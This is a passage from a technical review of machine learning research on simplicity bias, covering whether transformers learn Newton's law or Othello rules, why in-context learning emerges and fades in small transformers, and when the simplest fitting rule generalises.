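In a larger test, the network had to predict only the size of the force, after fine-tuning on about 9,000 solar systems. Vafa and colleagues made this test easier by including two labelled points from every test system, so that only the effect of distance remained to be worked out. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits given numbers, on five samples of the predictions. It returned five different formulas, including

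F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))  and  F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when it was run on the predictions of an oracle that only looked up the nearest known states.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This conclusion may be too strong. The five samples were random draws from the same test set, so the formulas may differ because the predictions follow no short formula and the search finds a different poor fit each time. Either way, the network did not use Newton's law to extrapolate. A variant with two bodies of similar mass did no better, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

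They also gave three language models from 2025 the positions in a solar system and 10 of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other values were poor. The test was small, and much stronger models have since appeared.

### Othello and positions on a line

The other experiments used Othello and a simpler task, the *lattice*, in which a marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. The state is the marker's position. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move. Every network's top prediction was always legal in the lattice task and legal at least 99% of the time in Othello, but the inductive bias scores were much worse.

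| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

In Othello, a transformer with random starting weights did as well on R-IB as one trained on 20 million games, and better on D-IB. The scores also depend on the number of states. The networks did better on shorter lines, with as few as two positions.

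Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group boards by their legal next moves, since the original training required only those. Different boards can have the same legal moves, so the researchers calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same moves and 0.63 on the others. All five kinds of network scored lower on pairs with the same moves, in both tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

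Next-token training directly rewards only accurate prediction. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue that it gives transformers no inherent incentive to compress the past into a compact state with consistent update rules. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, its representations became more compact and its planning improved.

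The low D-IB scores could have another explanation, however. A random label for every board is a very complicated function of the board. A network that represented the board but preferred simple functions of it would tend to give similar boards the same label, which would lower its D-IB. The R-IB scores are harder to explain this way, because the same board should get the same label however the players reached it.

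Earlier training on Othello games helped a great deal with simpler functions of the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict which colour had more discs. The transformer that had trained on Othello games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. So the network had learned something about the board that it could use for new tasks, although its predictions did not depend on the board alone.

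### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit model's failure to the design of the network and its inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word in a vocabulary. Each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, starts out random, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

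The model learned the order and spacing of the bins only roughly. Liu and colleagues searched the released model's embeddings for a direction along which the bins lie in their true order and spacing. The best direction explained about 86% of the variation (R² ≈ 0.86). When a circular orbit is plotted using positions along this direction, it turns into four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't compute a force that depends on distance without accurate distances.

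To study when a good map emerges, they trained small transformers on sine waves in one dimension, varying the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

Using one-eighth as many bins therefore reduces the error by a factor of about 16, since 8^1.33 ≈ 16. Getting the same reduction from more data would take about 11 times as many tokens. At the top of the fitted range, with 1,024 bins and 102,400 training tokens, the formula gives an error of about 0.009. With 128 bins and the same data, it gives about 0.0006.

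The formula is inaccurate far outside that range. For 7,000 bins and the 20 billion tokens of the original experiment, it predicts an error near 10⁻⁷, but the measured error was 0.14. Liu and colleagues also saw the gains slow in their own larger runs. A poor linear map may not be the whole explanation. The original network predicted positions very precisely, so it must have encoded them precisely in some form, perhaps a nonlinear one.

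Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers can avoid the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced this to errors that build up as the network generates an orbit step by step. Each prediction becomes part of the next input, and small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the noise and the number of bins both well chosen, numerical coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every training set size.

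The resulting network still did not represent force accurately. It received up to 100 earlier positions as input, and probes recovered the measurements of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) but the force less well (R² ≈ 0.9). It apparently used a method closer to Kepler's, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

Liu and colleagues then restricted the network to the two most recent positions. The results reversed, with an R² of 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough here. Over a short time step Δt,

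next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun. In these simulations Δt was 0.2 and the sun's pull was 1/r², so the size of the last term was 0.04 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 2. A network that sees only two positions can hardly fit an ellipse, but it can compute the last term from the current position.

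The same orbits therefore supported both a curve-fitting solution and a law-like one, and the architecture determined which was easier to learn. Neither is simpler in every sense, because the force rule needs only two positions and one short formula, while a transformer with a long memory can easily combine the many positions that the ellipse rule uses. Unlike an ordinary shortcut, the ellipse rule is exactly right for a single planet, and the networks with longer memories predicted better because averaging over many points reduces the effect of noise. The ellipse rule should fail if a second large planet disturbed the orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would cope better with such changes.

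Liu and colleagues' result explains part of the original failure but doesn't show that their fix works in general. All their planets orbited the same sun, whereas the star's mass varied in the data of Vafa and colleagues. When the mass is unknown, a network needs at least a third position to estimate the strength of the pull. Choosing two positions also builds in some knowledge of physics. Finally, the linear probes that Liu and colleagues used showed that the network represents force. They did not show that it would use force to learn a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe measures.

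### What fine-tuning does to the law

Another reply is that the test's fine-tuning destroyed knowledge the network already had. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, where they repeated the orbit experiment. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 sets of solar systems outside the training distribution, the probe's predictions of force had a correlation of 0.91 with the truth. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy depended on the network's processing. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the truth.

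They traced the damage to the deeper layers, where fine-tuning weakened the representation of speed and distance but left that of mass intact. They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. They argue that a network trained on such a narrow dataset can reduce its error with rules that don't hold elsewhere, and that learning these rules overwrites more general knowledge.

That explanation fits the fine-tuning on our solar system, which has only one star, but it fits the larger test less well. Vafa and colleagues drew the star masses in that test from a wide range, and the formulas were still nonsensical.

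Internò and colleagues also found that a fine-tuning test can make a network look better than it was, as well as worse. In a simulation of exploding stars, their networks predicted poorly, and linear probes detected little trace of the stars' internal energy. Full fine-tuning still produced a correlation of 0.71, apparently by learning the task from scratch.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. Internò and colleagues ask whether the trained network represents the force, and it does, at least approximately. Vafa and colleagues ask whether the network uses that representation when adapting to a new task, and with ordinary fine-tuning it did not. A law learned beforehand is of little use to someone adapting the model to new problems if the adaptation erases it.

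### Many local rules in Othello models

Researchers have also looked for the law-like solution inside Othello-GPT and found what looks more like a large collection of small rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) describes one rule for four neighbouring squares in a row. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's disc". The rule is often right, and later layers correct it in the positions where it is wrong.

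The network appears to find legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make some move legal. Lin and colleagues found neurons in three of the eight layers that detect at least 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Each neuron is tied to a move on one square. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps because corner moves can't be legal early in a game. Switching off a typical pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percentage points. Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network has no single compact algorithm, though they could not rule one out.

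Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. In one layer, short rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, the move that depended on it lost nearly all its probability in 8% of cases, about ten times as often as when a different pattern made the same move legal. Because the rate was still so low, the network must have other ways of finding the move.

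Readers of Lin and colleagues' post objected that a collection of local rules may simply be what an algorithm looks like when it runs in parallel. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also makes local checks, one square and one direction at a time. Othello-GPT can't update the board move by move, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. The whole collection of rules may still have a short description length if one short instruction, such as "check this pattern on every square", generates them all. But the network seems to store the rules separately for each square, so the copies can differ.

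How much this matters depends on how well the rules work together. An exact algorithm would give illegal moves zero probability. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives them stays low for most of the game but reaches about 7% near the end.

Newer evidence also suggests that the board representation is quite general. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single transformers on two versions of Othello at once, including one in which players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. Edits based on a probe from one game changed the network's moves in the other almost as well as edits based on that game's own probe. When the two games differed only in that the names of the squares were scrambled, the network's two board representations were nearly the same apart from a rotation. These results show that the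 network shares a board representation between games, even if it computes the board with many local rules.

Whether a model learns the rules also depends heavily on its training games. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the two Othello models of Li and colleagues, one trained on random legal games and the other on championship games. They forced each model to continue after legal moves that it had not chosen. The model trained on random games still played almost perfectly legal games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so a model can predict championship games fairly well from players' habits. Random games have no such habits, so only the rules of Othello help to predict the next move.

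## Is in-context learning a product of simplicity bias, and does it last?

In-context learning means adapting to a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Given a few English words with their French translations and one more English word, a language model will usually supply the missing translation. It could do this by recognising a task it saw in training, or by using a general procedure for working out tasks from examples. A list of remembered tasks gets longer as tasks are added, while the procedure stays the same length, as with the table and the program for modular addition. A network with a simplicity bias should therefore learn the procedure once its training tasks are varied enough. Experiments on small transformers largely support this, but many of these networks lose the procedure if training continues.

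### Remembering tasks or solving them

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, ran a typical version of the standard experiment. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, t. Each input x is also a list of eight numbers, and its output y is t₁x₁ + … + t₈x₈ plus a little noise. The transformer reads a sequence of 16 input–output pairs that share the same t, and predicts each output from the pairs before it and the current input. Carroll and colleagues picked the task for each sequence at random from a fixed set, so the hidden lists recurred, but the inputs were always new.

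There are two good ways to do this. A *memorising* solution stores the training tasks, checks how well each one fits the pairs seen so far, and averages them with weights proportional to exp(−E/2σ²). Here E is the task's total squared error on those pairs and σ² is the variance of the noise. A *generalising* solution estimates t from the pairs alone. The best such method here is ridge regression, a least-squares fit pulled slightly towards zero:

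t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

where the rows of X are the inputs and Y lists the outputs.

To see the difference, suppose each task is one number instead of eight, the training tasks are 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.125. The network has seen one pair, with x = 1.

| Task behind the prompt | Output seen | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 (new) | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

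The memorising solution is better on the training task and hopeless on the new one, because it can only choose among tasks it knows.

Early work showed that the training data affect which solution a network learns. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) found that transformers developed in-context learning only when the data had certain properties. They used "bursty" prompts, which always include an example of the class the model must predict, much as related words cluster in real text. Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of regression tasks. Their fully trained transformers behaved like the memorising solution when there were few tasks, and like ridge regression when the number of tasks exceeded a threshold.

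Lower training loss can't explain that threshold. For any finite number of tasks, the memorising solution has the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution, although its advantage over the general procedure shrinks as tasks are added. Something else must make networks learn the general procedure, and simplicity is an obvious candidate.

Diversity can also work by making an easy rule unreliable. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* analyses a one-layer transformer that has to copy whatever symbol followed the first appearance of a special trigger. The network can find the trigger and copy the next symbol, or it can use a simpler shortcut and copy from a fixed position, which works only if the answer is usually in the same place. The paper proves that the diversity of the input sequences determines which mechanism the network learns, with greater diversity ruling out the shortcut.

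### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold by treating training as Bayesian inference over two strategies, M (memorise) and G (generalise). Each strategy starts with a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity and β is a constant fitted to the experiments. Training then supplies evidence, which favours M because M predicts the training data better. After N training steps, the log of the odds of M against G is

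η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − C

where ΔL is the amount by which M's average loss is lower, C is the penalty for M's extra complexity, and α and γ are two more fitted constants. The predicted output is an average of the two strategies' outputs, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on M.

An ideal Bayesian learner would accumulate evidence in proportion to N. Wurgaft and colleagues assume slower growth, because a neural network's loss typically falls as a power law in the amount of training. If α is 0.5, for example, four times as much training gives only twice as much evidence.

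Some made-up numbers show how one formula can produce both the threshold and the later loss of the procedure. Suppose α = 0.5 and γ = 1. If the penalty C is 100 and the loss gap ΔL is 0.5 with a modest number of tasks, the odds are even when √N = 200, or at 40,000 steps. Adding tasks makes M more complex and reduces its advantage. If C rises to 200 and ΔL falls to 0.25, the odds are not even until √N = 800, or 640,000 steps.

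On this account, the apparent threshold in the number of tasks needed for a network to generalise depends partly on when training stops. If it stops at 100,000 steps, the first network memorises and the second generalises. But the first network also generalised for its first 40,000 steps, and the second would eventually memorise if training continued. Researchers call this appearance and later loss of a general solution *transience*.

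Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, a classification task, and a task in which a network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn based on the earlier draws. In the urn task, M infers which known urn the balls probably came from, while G mainly counts the balls of each type so far. The researchers estimated K by running several compression programs on the code and data each strategy needs and keeping the smallest result.

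They fitted the three constants to checkpoints from 11 training runs and repeated this for many network widths, prompt lengths and task sizes. The predictions closely matched the transformers' outputs, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and an agreement score of 0.92 for classification. The formula also implies that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks. This held in the experiments, although at the highest task counts the switch came even later than predicted.

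This is a good fit for a model with three fitted constants, but it is weaker as evidence about simplicity. The strength of the penalty is itself fitted. M has to store every task, so its compressed size grows with the number of tasks, and a cruder measure that counted stored tasks would probably behave similarly. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that program length is only loosely related to what is complex for a transformer to implement. They also found that wider networks had a smaller fitted penalty and memorised more.

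### A general solution that gives way

Carroll and colleagues measured the complexity of the networks themselves. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on between 1 and 32,768 regression tasks, and on an unlimited supply. With very few tasks, the networks learned the memorising solution directly. With 16 to 128 tasks, their error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as they specialised in their training tasks. With 362 tasks or more, they approached ridge regression and remained close to it.

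The explanation resembles that of Wurgaft and colleagues, but it uses the learning coefficient λ from singular learning theory, which tends to be low for simple solutions. To estimate λ, Carroll and colleagues used a noisy form of gradient descent to sample many settings near a network's final weights, then averaged how much the loss rose. A smaller rise means a lower λ. The method works only on actual networks, so they used networks trained on few tasks in place of the memorising solution and networks trained on many tasks in place of ridge regression.

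For the smallest sets of tasks, the memorising networks had a lower λ than the ridge networks. With only one task, the network can multiply every input by the same fixed list of numbers, so simplicity and accuracy both favour memorising. As the number of tasks grew, λ for the memorising networks rose, passing the ridge value around when transience began. Simplicity bias therefore favours the general procedure only when there are enough tasks that memorising is more complex.

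Two results don't fit the theory well. The estimated complexity of the memorising networks stopped rising above 32 tasks, although they had more tasks to store, perhaps because they only approximated the memorising solution. The theory also predicts that every network should eventually abandon ridge regression, since memorising has lower loss for any finite number of tasks, but networks trained on more than 362 tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including too little training and too little capacity, but couldn't decide between them.

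### Races between circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds with different causes. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of first-order Markov chains, each with ten symbols. In such a chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one.

All the networks started with a general but crude method, counting how often each symbol had appeared in the prompt. Some then moved on to the best general method, counting which symbols had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The circuit that does this is called an *induction head*. One attention layer records, at each symbol, which symbol came before it. A second layer finds the places where that record matches the current symbol and averages the symbols there. Neither layer is much use alone, so the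 loss plateaus until weak correlations in the data have strengthened both, and then it drops suddenly.

Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them and never formed the induction head. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to competition between the memorising circuit and the induction head. Whichever predicts better early on gets more weight in the output and more of the gradient, which slows the other, much as learning one feature can slow the learning of another. Near the threshold, among 64 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, some formed the induction head early and the others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

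The researchers then slowed the learning of the induction head without changing what the network could compute. This roughly doubled the number of chains needed for the induction head to be learned before the memorising circuit. Giving the memorising circuit a label for the chain that produced each sequence raised that number about tenfold. The first intervention is more informative because it leaves the loss and complexity of each finished solution unchanged, so a fixed penalty on complexity would not predict the change in threshold.

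The second threshold is about 7,000 chains, though this figure is an extrapolation because training loss was still falling slowly when the runs ended. Between the two thresholds, networks generalised first and began to memorise later, after a delay roughly proportional to 1/(7,000 − number of chains)². Going from 5,000 chains to 6,000 would therefore quadruple the delay. Gibson and colleagues suggest that above 7,000 the network can't reliably store and retrieve the chains. If so, the general procedure survives at high diversity because the network can't memorise the chains instead. That could also explain why the regression networks of Carroll and colleagues never stopped using ridge regression above their threshold.

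### Strategies that share parts

Researchers first reported in 2023 that in-context learning can also fade when a network classifies images. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, worked out why this happens in a small transformer. Each prompt contained two labelled handwritten characters, then a third to classify, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. Each of the 12,800 classes kept its label throughout training, so the network could either read the label from the prompt or remember it.

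Singh and colleagues tested which it did by swapping the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, the network gave the swapped label, but by the end it gave the label it had learned. Its accuracy was barely above chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt, so it was not relying on memory alone. Its final strategy was a hybrid, in which it used what it had memorised about the character to choose one of the labels in the prompt.

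The two strategies shared a second layer that copied a label from the prompt. The first layer initially linked each label to the character before it, but later stopped doing so. When Singh and colleagues combined first layers from different points in training with the final second layer, the network behaved almost exactly as it had at each of those points, except at the earliest stage. In-context learning did not emerge quickly on its own. The hybrid strategy, which developed slowly, enabled it to emerge by helping to build the second layer that both needed, and later displaced it.

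Simplicity explains less here, because which strategy is simpler depends on the measure. The hybrid strategy, which lasted, is simpler by number of layers, since a one-layer network can learn it and the in-context circuit uses two. But it is far more complex if one counts the 12,800 labels it has to store. The in-context strategy also persisted when the data were changed so that the matching character in the prompt was the identical image to the one being classified. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the hybrid strategy's long-run advantage.

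### Choosing the simplest rule in the prompt

When a network learns a task from examples in its prompt, several rules may fit those examples. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on a mixture of simple and complex tasks to see which rule they would use. One mixture contained first-order and third-order Markov chains. In a third-order chain the next symbol depends on the last three, so any first-order chain is also a third-order chain in which only the most recent symbol matters. A network that always used third-order statistics would eventually predict both kinds well, but would need much longer prompts than necessary for first-order chains.

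The trained transformers used first-order statistics on new first-order sequences and third-order statistics on new third-order ones. The result was similar in regression, where Deora and colleagues mixed tasks that depended on all ten input numbers with tasks that depended on only the first five. When a prompt contained between five and nine examples of a five-number task, a rule using five numbers and a rule using all ten could both fit perfectly, but the transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the five-number rule.

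Bayesian inference accounts for this without any explicit preference for simple rules. Suppose a learner considers each order equally likely beforehand. Richer chains can produce many more kinds of sequence, so the learner has to spread its probability more thinly over them. For a sequence X of T symbols from an alphabet of V, the log probability under order s is approximately

log p(X | s) ≈ (log-likelihood of the best-fitting chain) − ½ · V^s · (V − 1) · ln T

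The factor V^s · (V − 1) is the number of free parameters. With three symbols, a first-order chain has 6, two free probabilities for each of three current states. A second-order chain has 18, two for each of nine pairs of preceding symbols. At 200 symbols, ln T is about 5.3, and the penalties are 15.9 and 47.7 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The second-order chain is therefore preferred only if it fits better by about 32 nats, making the observed sequence roughly 60 trillion times as probable. If the sequence is really first-order, the extra parameters improve the fit by only about 6 nats on average, by fitting chance patterns.

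As in the free-energy formula, the penalty on the richer chain grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, while real evidence for that chain grows in proportion to the data. With a long enough prompt, the evidence therefore outweighs the penalty even if the sequence is only weakly second-order.

This in-context preference for simpler rules depends on the training tasks. When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on third-order chains, the networks did not use first-order statistics on first-order sequences. The same happened with regression. A general simplicity bias in the architecture or in gradient descent should have had some effect in these experiments. It seems more likely that the networks learned to prefer simple rules because simple tasks were common in training, which made that preference the best way to reduce the loss. The bias of a learned procedure is therefore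 separate from the bias that led the network to learn it, and evidence for the first is weak evidence for the second.

### A simpler starting point for attention

The way a transformer combines information from the prompt can also introduce a simplicity bias. An attention layer scores how relevant each earlier item i is, and uses the scores sᵢ to combine the items' values vᵢ. Linear attention uses the scores directly, while the standard softmax version exponentiates and rescales them:

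linear: (1/n) · Σ sᵢvᵢ

softmax: Σ e^(sᵢ)vᵢ / Σ e^(sᵢ)

Softmax attention can put nearly all the weight on one item, which is useful for looking something up. Pari, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Bias in Attention*, found that softmax did better on lookup tasks and linear attention did better on in-context regression. They then let networks learn a polynomial function of the attention scores, which can match linear attention exactly and approximate softmax. Networks that started out as linear attention performed nearly as well on each kind of task as the better of the two fixed versions.

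On regression, these networks also did better than ones that started near softmax. Both could express the same functions, so the starting point must have affected what training found. But simplicity may not have been the reason, because the linear start was both simpler and closer to a good answer. Adding up example outputs, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one, is already a rough form of linear regression.

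A stronger simplicity bias does not always help with in-context regression. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, compared gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights around which the loss stays low. In their theoretical analysis of linear attention, sharpness-aware minimisation had a weaker tendency to learn simple features first, which they identify as a key reason why it generalises better. This result can hold alongside that of Pari and colleagues, because it concerns the order in which a network learns features, while theirs concerns the shape of the function at the start of training.

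### From small transformers to language models

Some of these patterns also appear in language models. *A Distributional Simplicity Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Transformers* reports that transformers trained on natural language learn simpler interactions before more complex ones. Deora and colleagues tested for an in-context preference in GPT-4 by prompting it with labelled strings of five to seven bits. In some prompts, every label matched both the first bit and the majority of three other bits. On a new string where these two rules disagreed, GPT-4 mostly gave the first bit. When the examples ruled out the first-bit rule, its answers agreed with the majority rule more often. The test covered only one pair of rules on an older model, with 50 prompts per setting, and the first bit may stand out for reasons other than simplicity.

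The finding that in-context learning is transient is harder to extend to language models. In the small experiments, the network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of tasks or classes until it can store them. Internet text has no such fixed set, and it mixes facts that recur constantly with names and formats that hardly ever do. According to Carroll and colleagues' summary, Chan, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024 that in-context learning arises because it is initially more accurate for rare classes, and that it is replaced class by class as the network trains on enough examples to rely on its weights. If this applies to internet text, a language model could answer common questions from memory and still work out unfamiliar tasks from the prompt.

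Increasing scale could make in-context learning either more or less transient. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorise more readily, which would make transience more likely in large models, but larger models usually also train on more varied data, which delays it. The small experiments vary width and data diversity over ranges far below those of current language models, and the constants in their formulas must be refitted for each new setting. We therefore can't use them to predict how long a particular in-context skill would last in a large model, or whether more training would remove it.

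## When the simplest rule that fits is also the right one

A bias towards simple functions helps when the right rule is the simplest one that fits the training data, and does harm when a simpler wrong rule also fits. Which case applies can depend on the amount of data as well as on the rules.

### Filling in missing combinations

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, trained a diffusion model to draw circles. Each picture had a light or dark background and a circle that was blue or red and large or small. They wrote each of the eight combinations as three bits. The training set contained 50,000 pictures each of 000, 001, 010 and 100, so no training picture differed from the 000 type in more than one way. The trained model also correctly drew the other four combinations, which were not in the training set.

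The training pictures don't determine what the model should draw for the missing combinations, and the network could have represented many wrong answers. Ge and colleagues studied a smaller problem to find out what distinguished the correct answer. In this problem, a two-layer network receives three numbers and has to return them unchanged. A network trained only near four points also copied correctly near the other four. They then trained about 110 networks to copy correctly near the first four points but give wrong outputs near the others, for instance 100 in place of 011. These networks consistently had a larger weight norm than those that copied correctly near all eight points.

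This is an easy case for simplicity bias. Copying is a linear function, so one formula covers all eight combinations, while a function that fits the familiar combinations but gets the unfamiliar ones wrong has to curve somewhere between them. The training data also contained no shortcut. Each attribute changed while the other two stayed fixed, so none could substitute for another, whereas in Waterbirds the bird and the background nearly always change together.

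The theory that Ge and colleagues build on these experiments assumes that the true model is the simplest of those that fit. Let R(β) measure the complexity of a model with weights β, for example by the sum of squares. The assumption is that the true weights β* solve

minimise R(β) over all β with the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution

The theorems also assume that the shift changes which inputs occur but not how outputs depend on them. They show how fast a learner finds the true model if that model is the simplest, but they don't address why it should be simple.

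The learner in the theorems minimises its average training loss plus a penalty λR(β), which weakens as the number of examples n grows. If every wrong model that fits equally well has an R at least Δ higher than the true model's, the bound on the learner's extra loss on the shifted data falls as 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Part of this bound is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap in simplicity makes that part four times as large.

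When wrong models can be almost as simple as the true one, the rate becomes about

n^(−(1 − 2/(3τ)))

where τ describes how close such models must be to the true weights. The theorem requires τ to be at least 9. At τ = 9 the exponent is about −0.93, which is only slightly slower than 1/n.

However, the condition behind this result looks too strong. It requires a wrong model whose R is higher by Δ to lie within Δ^τ of the true weights, a distance of one billionth when Δ = 0.1 and τ = 9. But R must also vary smoothly, so it can hardly change over such a short distance. If the wrong models form a continuous path leading up to the true weights, the difference in R shrinks at least in proportion to the distance, so the condition as stated can't hold along the whole path.

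The fixed-gap theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks either. Swapping two hidden units gives different weights with the same outputs and the same R, so the gap is zero. Ge and colleagues discuss a simpler example of this problem and expect that treating equivalent weights as one model would solve it, but leave the proof to future work.

The central assumption fails in Shah and colleagues' slab data if the linear feature no longer predicts the label after the shift. That feature is the simplest and fits every training example, so a learner with this penalty would choose it no matter how much data it had.

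### How the favoured rule changes with more data

A shortcut that fails on some training examples becomes more costly as data are added. Marty and colleagues use their two-part code to work out when a learner should switch rules. For N examples, the expected total is

L(p) + N · (H + D(p))

L(p) is the description length of the model p. H is the number of bits per label that even the true probabilities would require, because some labels are unpredictable. D(p) is the number of extra bits per label that result from using p's probabilities instead of the true ones (the average Kullback–Leibler divergence). H is the same for every model, so the choice depends only on

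L(p) + N · D(p)

The description is a one-off cost, while the extra bits add up with every example. If rule 2 is longer than rule 1 but predicts better, it becomes the cheaper of the two when N exceeds

(L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

Marty and colleagues consider data from several *environments*, or sets of conditions under which a feature can relate to the label differently. Suppose bird photographs come from two nature reserves. In one, water birds stay on the water, and in the other they mostly stand on land. If you know which reserve a photograph came from, the background predicts the label very well, and the camera's noise pattern might reveal the reserve. A rule that combines the noise pattern, the background and the bird could be the most accurate on these photographs, but it might fail as soon as someone replaced a camera.

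The following numbers are invented. The "all-cue rule" uses everything in the image, including clues to the environment.

| Rule | Description length | Extra bits per example | Total at 1,000 examples | Total at 10,000 | Total at 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.40 | 500 | 4,100 | 80,100 |
| Robust rule | 900 | 0.05 | 950 | 1,400 | 10,900 |
| All-cue rule | 5,900 | 0 | 5,900 | 5,900 | 5,900 |

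The robust rule overtakes the shortcut at 800/0.35, or about 2,300 examples, because by then the shortcut's errors take more bits to encode than the robust rule's longer description adds. The all-cue rule overtakes the robust rule at 5,000/0.05, or 100,000 examples, when the 0.05 bits per example that the robust rule misses add up to the 5,000 bits needed to describe the environmental cues. More data from the same two reserves would contain no evidence that the cameras will change.

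The robust rule may not win at any dataset size. If the all-cue rule took only 1,000 bits to describe, the learner would switch to it straight from the shortcut at 2,250 examples. But if the robust rule predicts as well as any rule can, the learner never gains by switching from it to the all-cue rule, however much data there is. Waterbirds is probably like this, since the species determines the label. With fewer than about 170 examples and no label noise, listing the labels at one bit each takes fewer bits than using the shortcut, so the learner should memorise them.

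More varied training environments make the shortcut less predictive, so the learner should abandon it sooner. Marty and colleagues also point out that limiting the amount of training data could keep a learner from reaching the all-cue rule. Doing this in practice would require knowing roughly where the upper end of the range lies, and that requires knowing which cues are unreliable.

### A test with digits, colours and watermarks

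Marty and colleagues tested these predictions by training small networks to sort images of handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). They divided the images between two environments. In one, they coloured images with low labels green and images with high labels red, and in the other they reversed the colours. In some experiments, the last column of pixels also held a watermark, a random pattern from a bank specific to the image's environment. A network can work out the label exactly from the colour and watermark together, but only if it has learned which environment each pattern belongs to.

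Their main comparison used two settings:

| | Testing the lower end | Testing the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Split between environments | 75% and 25% | 50% and 50% |
| Accuracy from the digit | 100% | 85% |
| Accuracy from colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy from colour and watermark | no watermark | 100%, after learning 100 patterns |

In the second setting, the digit matched the label only 85% of the time because the researchers had flipped 15% of the labels. They chose the colours after flipping the labels, so the colours matched the flipped labels.

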